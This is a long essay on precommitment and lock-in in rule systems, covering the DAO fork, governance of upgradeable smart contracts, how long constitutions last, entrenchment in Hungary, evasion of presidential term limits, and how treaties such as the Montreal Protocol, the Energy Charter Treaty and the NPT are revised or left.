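The philosopher Jon Elster developed these ideas around the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of Elster's later book on the subject, lists what people may want to guard against, such as passion or a change in their own preferences. They protect themselves by removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, or keeping themselves from learning that they exist.

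Many writers have thought that a constitution binds a whole people as Ulysses bound himself to the mast. Elster's chapter on constitutions quotes Spinoza, who made this comparison and observed that the ancient Persians worshipped their kings as gods, yet even those kings could not repeal an established law. Elster once took the comparison seriously, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he says that the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip helped change his mind by telling him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He adds that Ulysses constrained others too, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

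There are good reasons to doubt that a constitution binds its makers the way Ulysses had himself bound to the mast. A party that expects to lose the next election can write rules that its opponents will have to live under, and later generations had no part in writing them. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the legal theorist Stephen Holmes discusses the old puzzle of how government by consent can rest on a document that pre-empts later consent. *Constitutional precommitment* (2009), a reply to Holmes, argues that someone is no longer a partner in self-government if the community's decisions systematically discriminate against him or violate his rights, and that the community has then split into two groups, one ruling the other.

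Whether the club's members bound themselves depends largely on what they knew when they chose unanimity. If nobody could tell who would become the holdout, they all accepted the same risk, and "self-binding" is a fair description. But if the treasurer drafted the rule while already negotiating her commission, she was binding the other nine members.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who told them to tie him to the mast or the one who later begs to be released. With one man, they should usually trust the earlier Ulysses, who gave his orders with a clear head. The choice is harder when thousands of people have committed themselves to a program and then find that it is giving their money away.

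### The DAO

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It can run smart contracts, programs that hold money and move it automatically when certain conditions are met. The DAO ("decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund that ran on such programs. According to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*, it sold about 1.15 billion tokens between 30 April and 28 May 2016 for about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth some $150 million. National Law Review's *SEC report investigation concludes DAO tokens were securities* explains that the fund planned to invest the money in digital projects and that buyers expected a share of the earnings.

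Token holders could propose projects, but they could vote only on proposals that a group of curators had approved. The SEC, the American securities regulator, later observed that even a proposal to replace a curator needed this approval. The curators could therefore use the fund's revision rule to protect their own positions. Varma, a professor who blogs about financial markets, objects that the SEC ignored dissatisfied holders' option to split off and form a "child DAO" with a new curator. This option gave members a fairly easy exit, which many contracts do not offer.

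On 17 June 2016 an attacker used that exit, the splitting procedure, together with a flaw in the code to divert 3.6 million ether, almost a third of what the fund had raised. People had been worrying about such flaws since late May. The program carried out every transfer exactly as its code specified, so anyone who believed that the code was the whole agreement had to accept that the agreement allowed the transfers, though most of those involved thought they were theft.

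The code also made the attacker wait about four weeks before he could withdraw the ether from the child DAO. Nobody had designed this delay for such an emergency, but it was the kind Schelling had in mind, and it gave the others time to change Ethereum itself. According to LexBlog, the founders of Slock.it, the company behind the fund, worked with others to bring about a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's underlying code that moved the diverted ether to a recovery address. Investors who adopted the fork could exchange their tokens for ether and got back what they had put in.

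Nobody could force the people who ran Ethereum's computers to install the new version, but most of them did. Others kept the old ledger running, with the attacker's transfers intact, and it became a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

The supposedly unstoppable contract thus turned out to be reversible, but the fund's investors could not have reversed it by voting. That took an informal agreement among the people who maintained and used the underlying system. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that Ethereum still adopts changes mostly in this way, through discussion among users, developers and researchers rather than a formal vote. Anyone assessing whether a smart contract can be changed therefore has to ask whether its members can change it, who can change the system it runs on, and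 whether those people would act if less than $50 million were at stake.

The fork also let both sides have their way, which the ten-member club cannot do. Anyone who owned ether before the fork owned it on both ledgers afterwards. Copying a ledger is easy, but a currency is worth more when more people accept it, so those who stayed with Ethereum Classic for their principles were at a disadvantage, much like someone who uses technology B while everyone else uses A. Their principle had some merit. People who can agree to reverse a theft can also agree to reverse a payment they merely dislike, and a contract is less useful as a commitment device if a large enough group can set it aside.

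### Who can change the code now?

Programmers have since found ways to make smart contracts revisable without splitting a blockchain. A common method uses a proxy, a small contract with a permanent address that forwards each request to a second contract containing the rules. Whoever controls the proxy can point it at a different set of rules while users keep sending money to the same address. *The Dark Side of Upgrades (2025)* identified 83,085 upgraded contracts in 20,902 chains of successive versions and found that existing tools miss many of these upgrades, so users may not know that the terms have changed.

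This brings back the human control that the code was supposed to replace. According to *FlexiContracts (2025)*, which proposes an alternative, many upgrade methods rely on a central authority that could abuse its power. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum (2025)* mentions several forms of authority, including votes, contracts that need several people's signatures, and single accounts. It describes a single account in charge of an application with thousands of users as a sign of bad governance. If one person holds the key, that person decides how long the contract binds its users.

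A vote of token holders is less safe than it sounds, because a few holders usually have most of the votes. Pahari and colleagues examined blockchain data from 1 September 2025 for 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. *Fairness in Token Delegation (2025)* reports Gini coefficients above 0.94 for voting power in the major DAOs it covers, where 0 means all holders have equal power and 1 means one holder has all of it. Those coefficients are high partly because they count every wallet that contains a few pence. Nouns is stronger evidence, because its ownership is unusually broad and nine holders still have half the supply. *Slaying the Dragon (2025)* reports that, in actual decisions, voters with more than 5% of the vote on a proposal control 76.2% of the voting power.

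When each club member had one vote, seven of the ten could outvote the treasurer. If votes were instead proportional to tokens and she owned four of the ten, she could block the change alone. Large holders may not be the only people with influence. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance (2026)* finds that how voters allocate their voting power is associated with the proposal author's choice and with an option's position on the ballot, although this does not prove that either one influences voters.

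Some of the concentration comes from measures that DAOs adopted for good reasons. A raider can buy a large number of tokens, vote to give himself the treasury and then sell the tokens. Ten of the 28 attacks in a study that Pahari and colleagues cite worked this way. Several DAOs responded with staking, which requires holders to lock up their tokens before they can vote, so that a raider would be stuck with tokens that the attack had made worthless. None of the DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' sample that use staking has suffered such an attack.

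In Curve, an exchange for digital currencies, holders must lock their tokens for four years to get the maximum voting power and share of the profits. Many didn't want to wait that long, so they turned to Convex, an intermediary that locks tokens for its customers. It gives them substitute tokens that pay most of the profits and that they can sell at any time, but it keeps the votes. Convex now controls 53% of the voting power in Curve, and a similar intermediary, Aura, controls 65% in Balancer.

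Ordinary holders found the token lock-up so unpleasant that they gave away their power to change it. As Convex's customers, they can leave but can't change the rules. They can't exchange their substitute tokens for the originals through Convex, so they have to find a buyer, often at a large discount. The buyer gets no vote either, and even if every current customer sold, the votes would stay with Convex.

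Delegation, which lets holders lend their votes to someone better informed, has a milder version of the same problem. In Gitcoin, the ten largest delegates' share of the voting power is 19.5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. But holders who dislike what their delegate does can take their votes back at any time, so this concentration lasts only as long as they accept it or fail to notice it.

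Two of the 48 DAOs, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, elect councils of seven for six-month terms. The elections take place outside the blockchain, so the outgoing members have to hand over the keys themselves. If they refused, they would keep control despite the election result. Arbitrum and Synthetix, two organisations outside the sample, use a smart contract that transfers power to the new council whether or not the outgoing members agree.

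## Do constitutions that are hard to change last longer?

Unlike members of a club or a DAO, most people who live under a constitution never chose it, and the people who wrote it may be long dead. Thomas Jefferson thought this made permanent constitutions illegitimate. In his letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, he started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the land and take its produce but may not limit how the next generation uses it.

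Jefferson argued that if a man could burden his land with debts after his death, he could spend the produce of several generations to come, and the land would belong to the dead. He reasoned that a society has no more rights than its members, so a generation has no right to do this either. Because people are born and die every day, he had to define when a generation ends. He treated a decision as valid until most of the adults alive when it was made had died. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He called enforcing any constitution, law or public debt for longer "an act of force, and not of right".

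Jefferson, in effect, wanted every law to have a sunset clause. He argued in the letter that the next generation's freedom to repeal laws was not as good as expiry, because a majority cannot always get its way. Factions capture assemblies, bribes corrupt them, and the people cannot easily assemble themselves. A law that nobody much wants can therefore survive because removing it takes effort.

Madison replied the following February that the obstacles to repealing a bad law would also make it hard to renew a good one. He warned that if a country's factions could not agree in the nineteenth year, it might be left with no government and no property law. Land would lose value as the expiry date approached, and shrewd people would profit at the expense of the rest. He also thought that a government gains useful respect simply by being old.

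He pointed out that the dead leave improvements as well as debts. A war to repel a conqueror benefits people not yet born, so they can fairly be asked to pay some of the cost. He proposed that a generation should not charge the next more than the value of what it hands on.

Madison's deepest objection to Jefferson's proposal that constitutions expire after 19 years was that people consent to an established constitution tacitly, by not objecting to it. Without tacit consent, he argued, even majority rule would fail, because a minority has no natural duty to obey a majority. Everyone would first have to agree to majority rule, including each person who came of age later. This is awkward for Jefferson, who chose 19 years because a majority of the adults alive when a constitution was adopted would have died by then.

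But silence is weak evidence of consent if objecting would achieve nothing. Madison admitted that his doctrine was dangerous, and hoped that well-designed government would reduce the danger. If the living can amend a constitution with reasonable effort, their leaving it unchanged is some evidence of consent. The question is then how hard a constitution should be to amend.

### How long constitutions last

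*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers the new constitutions, amendments and suspensions of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. Of the 792 constitutional systems it counts, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force.

The study used event-history analysis, which estimates the chance that a constitution that has survived so far will end in the coming year, and how that chance varies with wars, coups, national wealth and the constitution's own provisions. Averaging the lifespans of only the constitutions that have ended would give too low a figure, because some of the longest-lived are still in force.

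The average lifespan was 17 years. Half of all constitutions had ended by age 18, about 7% ended before age two, and only 19% reached 50. Western European constitutions lasted 32 years on average and African ones about ten. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the book that followed in 2009, gives a median lifespan of 19 years, which by coincidence is Jefferson's figure. About half of the replacements came into force within three years of a change of regime, rather than in the orderly way Jefferson had in mind.

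Constitutions that were easier to amend lasted much longer. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Elkins and his co-authors estimated how features of the amendment procedure, such as the majority required and the number of bodies that must agree, affected the chance of an amendment in a given year, then scored each constitution on its procedure alone. They did not use the number of amendments as the measure because the events that cause amendments also cause replacements. Their explanation is that a leader who cannot get what he wants under the rules has more reason to scrap them.

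Constitutions that the public ratified, by referendum or through an elected convention, also lasted longer in democracies but not in autocracies. A constitution has no outside enforcer, so citizens and officials have to resist a leader who breaks it. Each will hesitate unless the others seem likely to join in. If people know and respect the text, they can all recognize at the same time that a leader has broken it.

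Elkins and colleagues expected long, detailed constitutions to be replaced sooner than others, but found that they lasted slightly longer. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, suggest that detail is a sign that the parties trusted one another enough to settle things, and that it can give powerful groups a stake in the document. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the result, which nobody had predicted.

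Norway's constitution, which dates from 1814, fits well with the theory that constitutions last longer when they are flexible, inclusive and detailed. A proposed amendment goes to one parliament, and a parliament elected later can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. Norwegians have made 316 amendments in 67 different years, turning a monarchy with a small electorate into a parliamentary democracy. The American constitution is older still, though it has little flexibility, inclusion or detail. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) treats it as an exception, comparing it to Jeanne Calment, who smoked until she was 117 and lived to 122.

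Some of the link between flexibility and long life comes from how the data classify changes. A change counts as an amendment if politicians followed the existing procedure and as a replacement if they did not, so the same overhaul could end a constitution in one country but not in another. South Korea has thoroughly rewritten its constitution several times by amendment, but this is unusual. Across 92 features, a constitution amended in a given year typically correlates at 0.98 with its text before those amendments, while a new constitution correlates at only 0.53 with the one it replaced.

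### The rule and the habit

Ginsburg and Melton later cast doubt on the importance of the formal amendment rule. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they found that "amendment culture" is a better predictor than the rule of how often a country amends its constitution. They define amendment culture as shared attitudes to amendment, whatever the proposal, and measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

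Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, note that Ginsburg and Melton include their own earlier work among the flawed attempts to measure how hard amendment is. This criticism affects the 70% and 13% figures, because the flexibility score behind them came from the written amendment procedure. If that procedure is a poor guide to how often countries amend their constitutions, it is unclear what the score measured.

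Political habits can matter more than formal amendment procedures. In Britain an ordinary majority in Parliament can change almost any constitutional rule, but politicians usually choose not to. Greece requires an election between the two stages of an amendment to give voters a say. According to Contiades and Fotiadou, Greeks vote on other issues, and the real obstacle to amendment is distrust between the parties.

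The evidence for amendment culture also has a weakness, because a democracy that replaces its constitution usually keeps the old amendment procedure. If it keeps amending at the same rate, the cause could as easily be the procedure as the habit. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, also find that the past amendment rate is not a robust predictor once they control for broader measures of national culture.

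A reasonable interpretation is that a strict rule can prevent amendments, but a loose one doesn't produce them unless people also want the change. Separate evidence from Latin America gives some support to the claim that rigidity shortens a constitution's life. *Replacing and Amending Constitutions* presents statistical evidence that countries there are more likely to replace a constitution when politicians cannot adapt it through amendments or the courts. The size of the effect is uncertain, but this evidence gives little reason to think that making a constitution harder to change makes it last longer.

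### One deputy's veto

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth made its laws about as hard to change as possible. Under the *liberum veto*, any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could stop a measure by objecting. Because deputies treated all the laws of a session as a single package, one objection could also end the session and void everything it had agreed. In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński broke up a session by refusing to let it be extended, and others followed his example. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

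Many nobles valued the veto as protection against the king and one another. But it let any deputy block a decision, so a foreign government that wanted to keep the Commonwealth weak had to bribe only one of them. Russia and Prussia agreed in 1764 to preserve the veto. Reformers therefore had to overcome opposition from neighbouring states that were outside the arrangement but gained from its survival.

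Polish nobles could get round the rule by forming a confederation, a league for a stated purpose, because a Sejm that met under one could decide by majority. The Sejm that opened in 1788 met this way, and its constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto. It also called for a special session every 25 years to revise the constitution, close to Jefferson's interval. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what was left of the country.

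The veto lasted about 140 years, even as it left the state less and less able to tax, raise an army or reform itself. It was one of several causes of the Commonwealth's collapse.

### Principles that no amendment may touch

Most of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, is easy to change. Amendments need the support of two-thirds of each chamber, and more than sixty have passed. But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

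The drafters had in mind the Weimar constitution, which set no such limits. In March 1933, after the government had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act by more than the required two-thirds. The act let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. Article 79(3) could not have stopped armed men, but it would have denied them the claim that they were acting legally, which may matter to judges, officials and soldiers deciding whether to obey.

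Such a clause limits what today's Germans can do together. Article 146 leaves a way out, since the Basic Law ceases to apply if the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether the protected principles would bind that one too. The clause is also easier to defend than most because it protects democracy, among other principles, and a majority that abolished elections would deprive later majorities of the means to change course.

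Unamendable clauses can also protect much less attractive things. Ginsburg and Melton trace such clauses back to Norway in 1814, where amendments may not contradict the constitution's "spirit", and mention that Fiji's 2013 constitution similarly protects its immunity provisions. Those provisions shield people who took part in the country's coups. An unamendable clause is a safeguard if it keeps future decisions open, but a form of entrenchment if it protects particular people from those decisions.

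### Hungary's two-thirds laws

In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, which was more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. An earlier parliament had required four-fifths of deputies to agree on how to draft a new constitution, so that one side couldn't write it alone. But the same two-thirds could remove this rule, and Fidesz did so. In 2011 the coalition adopted a new constitution without any opposition votes.

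Hungary's new constitution leaves many subjects to "cardinal laws", which parliament can change only with the votes of two-thirds of the deputies present. These laws cover the courts, the media regulator and elections, and also matters that other countries leave to ordinary politics, such as basic rules on tax and pensions. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, objected in 2011 that elections mean less if the winner cannot change such policies.

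The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs call this sort of protection formal entrenchment in "Political Entrenchment and Public Law" (2015). It works through the legal rules for holding elections, passing and repealing laws, and amending constitutions. They argue that politicians can get the same result through functional entrenchment, in which ordinary policies change who will have power later. A government might weaken the trade unions that fund its opponents, or give citizenship to people who are likely to support it. Courts and scholars watch for formal entrenchment but mostly overlook functional entrenchment.

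Fidesz used both. In 2010 it made it easier for ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries to become citizens, and they could later vote from abroad. This changed the electorate, though one can defend it as justice for people cut off by the 1920 border changes. In 2014 about 95% of these new voters chose Fidesz. The party won about 45% of the national list vote and 133 of the 199 seats, exactly the number needed for a two-thirds majority.

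The government also gave its appointees long terms. The chief prosecutor served nine years and could stay on until two-thirds of parliament chose a successor. Constitutional judges served twelve years. A three-member council could veto the budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed one by the end of March. The old government's appointees could therefore, in principle, remove a new government from office.

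In the April 2026 election, as in the previous three, a challenger therefore needed 100 seats to form a government and 133 to amend the constitution. A new government with fewer than 133 seats has to accept the cardinal laws or declare them void, which would violate the constitution it is trying to repair. Fidesz passed these laws alone, and a new government with 133 seats can repeal all of them without Fidesz's consent.

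The two-thirds rule is a weaker guarantee of broad agreement than it looks, because Hungary's electoral system gives the largest party many more seats than its share of the vote, and one party with a clear lead can reach two-thirds alone. The rule then protects that party's constitutional changes only until a rival wins by a similar margin. Functional entrenchment is harder to reverse by vote. In 2021, for example, the government handed most state universities to foundations run by boards that choose their own successors. A new parliament can change the law on foundations, but it also has to recover the property and replace the board members, who can go to court.

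### Does easy amendment help autocrats?

Rigid rules are often harmful, but a president who wants to stay in power can take advantage of a constitution that is easy to amend. Term limits are the clearest test of this risk, because the person who gains most from removing one is usually the incumbent.

Difficult amendment procedures have often failed to stop such presidents. Elkins and colleagues describe how Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election, and how he declared it void in 1937 and issued another. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela faced too much opposition in the legislature to amend their constitutions, so they oversaw their replacement, in 1993 and 1999. In Brazil, Argentina and Colombia, where amendment was easier, later presidents had their term limits relaxed by amendment, and the constitutions survived.

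In the lifespan data, those last three cases count in favour of flexibility. But a constitution can last because presidents can change it whenever they want. Elkins and his co-authors acknowledge that an easy amendment procedure might tempt leaders to change limits they would otherwise have obeyed. Their data measure how long constitutions last, not how well they restrain anyone.

Mila Versteeg and colleagues surveyed presidents since 2000 in "The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion" (2020) and found that about a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay longer. None simply ignored the constitution. Amendment was the most common method, which supports the worry about easy revision, but others wrote a new constitution, put a loyal stand-in in office, or persuaded a court to reinterpret the limit. Attempts that failed did so mostly because of widespread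 popular resistance, and seldom because of a court.

Even an unamendable rule can fail without such resistance, as one did in Honduras. The country's constitution made its ban on presidential re-election unamendable, but the Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and the sitting president, Juan Orlando Hernández, won a second term in 2017. An unamendable clause still depends on the people who interpret it, which is one reason the idea of having AI systems enforce a constitution attracts some people and alarms others.

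Colombia's much more flexible constitution did better at about the same time. Álvaro Uribe had already won a second term through an amendment, and his supporters wanted a referendum on allowing a third. The Constitutional Court blocked the referendum in 2010, and he left office. Mexico's one-term limit also owes a good deal to public attachment. Elkins and colleagues treat it as unbroken since 1917, but Congress loosened it in the 1920s so that a former president, Álvaro Obregón, could return. He was assassinated before he took office, and the full ban was back by 1933.

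The amendment rule may still matter despite these cases. If presidents usually extend their rule by amendment, closing that route at least forces them to do something more conspicuous, which people have a better chance of noticing and resisting. But a uniformly rigid constitution also blocks changes that have nothing to do with keeping anyone in power. A constitution can instead restrict who benefits from an amendment. South Korea's allows amendments that lengthen the president's term or permit re-election, but they do not apply to the president in office when they are proposed. Koreans can therefore still change term limits, but the incumbent has much less to gain from persuading them to do so.

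## Why can some treaties be revised while others hold their members?

States have no parliament above them to pass laws over their objections. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty itself provides otherwise. States can also often leave a treaty altogether. Both rules make lock-in less likely, but some treaties hold states to their duties for decades after they leave, and others let a majority impose stricter duties on every member within about a year.

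The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investors in energy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is meant to confine nuclear weapons to the five countries that had already tested them. The three treaties differ on almost every clause that affects lock-in.

| | Montreal Protocol | Energy Charter Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
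|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the terms | A two-thirds majority can tighten limits on listed chemicals for everyone; new chemicals need ratification | Members adopt amendments unanimously, then ratify them | A majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, then ratification |
| Leaving | One year's notice, after four years | One year's notice, after five years | Three months' notice, with reasons |
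| After leaving | Members restrict trade in the chemicals with the leaver | Existing investments keep their protection for 20 years | The treaty's duties end; the UN Security Council may act |
| Checking compliance | National reports, a committee of members, and scientists who sample the air | Investors, who can take a state to arbitration | International inspectors, mainly in the non-nuclear states |
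| Gaining from the present terms | Makers and users of chemicals not yet phased out | Owners of existing investments | The five nuclear-weapon states, and any state that fears its neighbours would get the bomb |

### Limits that a majority can tighten

In 1987 the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica was a recent discovery, and scientists were not yet sure what caused it. As a modest first step, governments agreed to halve the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. They also agreed on a way to go further.

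Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* lets members adjust the limits on any listed chemical based on a scientific assessment. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting, and the members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, and no national parliament has to ratify the decision. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* reproduces the next clause, under which the decision binds all members and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice.

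An adjustment can be very short. In 1995, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using as milder substitutes for CFCs. The formula limits a country's HCFC use to its 1989 HCFC use plus that percentage of its 1989 CFC use. The limit for a country that used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs and no HCFCs in 1989 therefore fell from 3,100 tonnes to 2,800, with both gases weighted by the damage they do to ozone.

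The UN Environment Programme's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997. Members made more in 1999, and in 2007 they agreed to phase out HCFCs about ten years earlier than planned. They made all these changes by consensus. The possibility of a vote may still have helped, because a country that knows the others can outvote it has less reason to hold out.

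Under the Montreal Protocol's original voting rule, the two-thirds majority needed for an adjustment had to include countries responsible for at least half of the members' consumption, so the heaviest users could together block any adjustment. The 1990 London Amendment, published by UNEP, replaced this condition with separate majorities of the developing countries and of the rest. If 100 developing and 40 industrial countries vote, the developing countries have more than two-thirds of the votes by themselves, but they still need the votes of 21 industrial countries. Either group can therefore block an adjustment, but no single country can.

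Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This protects governments from making an open-ended commitment. A country that joined in 1987 knew which of its industries were at risk and accepted that other members might restrict them further, but it had not agreed to let a majority regulate whatever chemicals the majority chose. In 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. The United States ratified it only in 2022.

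A member of the Montreal Protocol can leave on a year's notice once it has had obligations for four years. The other members must then restrict trade with it in the controlled chemicals, and a developing country would also lose money from the fund that helps pay for substitutes. No member has left. Governments report their own figures and a committee of members reviews them, but this review can miss production that governments don't report. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, though no government had reported making it. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

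The United Nations (2018) said the ozone layer was healing and expected it to recover by about the middle of the century. A 2022 scientific assessment put recovery over the Antarctic at around 2066. The chemicals stay in the air for decades, so the original cuts alone would have left much more of them there. Repeatedly tightening the cuts was essential to the result, regardless of how much the voting rule contributed.

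### Leaving without getting out

Western governments negotiated the Energy Charter Treaty largely to encourage their companies to invest in the former Soviet bloc. A company cannot move an oil well or a power station if the government changes the rules. If it spends €100 million on a power station that earns €8 million a year, it needs twelve and a half years to recover the money. A government could offer generous terms until the station was running and then seize it. The treaty lets the company bring a claim before arbitrators. The Energy Charter Secretariat's *Energy Charter Treaty* page lists disputes between investors and host states among the treaty's main subjects.

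This promise would be worth much less if a government could cancel it by leaving. A government that gave notice at the end of the station's third year would be free of the promise after the fourth, when the company had earned only €32 million. Article 47 therefore protects existing investments for 20 years after a withdrawal takes effect. Lawyers call this a sunset clause, although it prolongs the treaty's duties.

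Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty on 1 January 2016. Its parliament had just restored a ban on drilling for oil and gas near the coast, and soon afterwards the government refused to let the British company Rockhopper produce oil from Ombrina Mare, a field in the Adriatic. Rockhopper was still able to begin arbitration in 2017 because it had invested before Italy left. Climate Case Chart's *Rockhopper v. Italy* puts the possible claim at $200–300 million, because the company wanted its expected profits as well as the money it had spent.

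On 23 August 2022 the tribunal found that Italy had unlawfully expropriated the company and ordered it to pay €190 million plus interest. According to *The Rockhopper Annulment*, the tribunal did not decide a separate claim of unfair treatment because the expropriation finding was enough to settle the case.

At Italy's request, a committee unanimously annulled the award on 2 June 2025. *ICSID Committee Annuls 190M Euro Award Against Italy For Arbitrator's Nondisclosure* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that one of the arbitrators had failed to disclose a criminal prosecution against him in Italy in the 1980s. Annulment on this ground, which is unrelated to the 20-year clause, leaves the underlying dispute open. Rockhopper has brought its case again, and *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* (2026), from IISD, a research institute that follows investment disputes, reports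 that a new tribunal is in place. Italy could therefore still have to pay under a treaty that it left more than ten years ago. IISD adds that a ruling against Italy could expose other states to large claims over similar bans.

Many others have left the treaty since Italy did, including France, Germany and Poland in 2023 and Britain and the EU itself in 2025. Several EU members remain in the treaty in their own right. Investors from outside the EU who invested before the EU left can use the 20-year clause against it until June 2045. Those who invest now get no such protection, so the duties under the clause will shrink as old plants close.

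In principle, the states that made these promises could release one another from them. The EU and 26 of its 27 members tried something like this in 2024, when they declared that the treaty does not give a company from one member state the right to bring a case against another member state. Arbitrators have mostly heard such cases anyway. Companies hold the right to sue, and it is unclear how far the states can take it away from those that have already relied on it.

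A state that leaves also loses its vote on the treaty's future. On 3 December 2024 the remaining members adopted the Energy Charter Conference's *Amendments to the Energy Charter Treaty* (2024), which affirm the right to regulate and narrow the grounds on which an investor can complain of unfair treatment. For example, an investor can no longer object merely because it expected the law to stay the same, unless the government made a specific commitment. Because Italy has left, it cannot ratify these changes, and the old wording still governs claims against it.

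In 2022, negotiators agreed on a revision of the Energy Charter Treaty that would have let the EU and Britain end protection for existing fossil fuel investments ten years after the revision took effect. The EU's members could not agree to support it, and the EU later chose to leave the treaty, which keeps those investments protected for 20 years after withdrawal. Staying and revising the treaty might have ended a state's duties to the foreign owner of an old coal plant sooner than leaving will. But revision required the consent of other members, and nobody could be sure of getting it.

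The clause has a legitimate purpose, and a much shorter period would not have protected the power station in the example. Still, twenty years is a long time to make a government pay for changing a policy that its voters no longer want. The people who gain most from the clause have no vote on it because they are not members of the treaty, but they do not need a vote to benefit.

### Nuclear weapons and a date in 1967

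The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire such weapons and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament but sets no deadline.

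India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested one before 1967. India could therefore join only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined.

The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it. An amendment needs votes from a majority of the 191 members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member then on the IAEA's 35-seat board. France alone could therefore block an amendment that the other 190 members supported. An amendment that passes binds only the states that ratify it.

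The non-nuclear members originally had one power that the five nuclear-weapon states could not veto. Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide, by simple majority, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes how many developing countries feared that an indefinite extension would let the five keep their arsenals forever. The Acronym Institute reports that, before the conference, rolling 25-year extensions were one of the two most likely outcomes. That would have reopened the question in 2020.

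Indonesia and South Africa proposed a bargain instead. The members would make the treaty permanent, but also strengthen its five-yearly reviews and adopt a programme of disarmament, including a ban on nuclear tests and talks on limiting the material for bombs. The members also passed a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Few states wanted a divisive vote, so the members adopted the extension without one; as Kimball and Rydell put it, "there was a consensus that a majority existed".

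The non-nuclear states gave up their legal power to let the NPT lapse in exchange for political promises. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has still not come into force, and the talks on bomb material have made almost no progress. Keeping the power might not have helped much, though, because a country that threatened to let the NPT lapse would have been threatening its own protection against nuclear-armed neighbours.

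### How North Korea left

A state can leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Kirgis, 2003) points out that each state judges this for itself. The treaty has no procedure for deciding whether the state is acting in good faith. North Korea's inspection agreement was to last only while it remained a member, so leaving the treaty would also end the inspections.

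North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of nuclear help (du Preez and Potter, 2003, *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*). In 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its records and asked to see two more sites, it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice a day before the three months ran out. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Chronology*). Most other members thought it had to serve a new three-month notice, which would end on 10 April.

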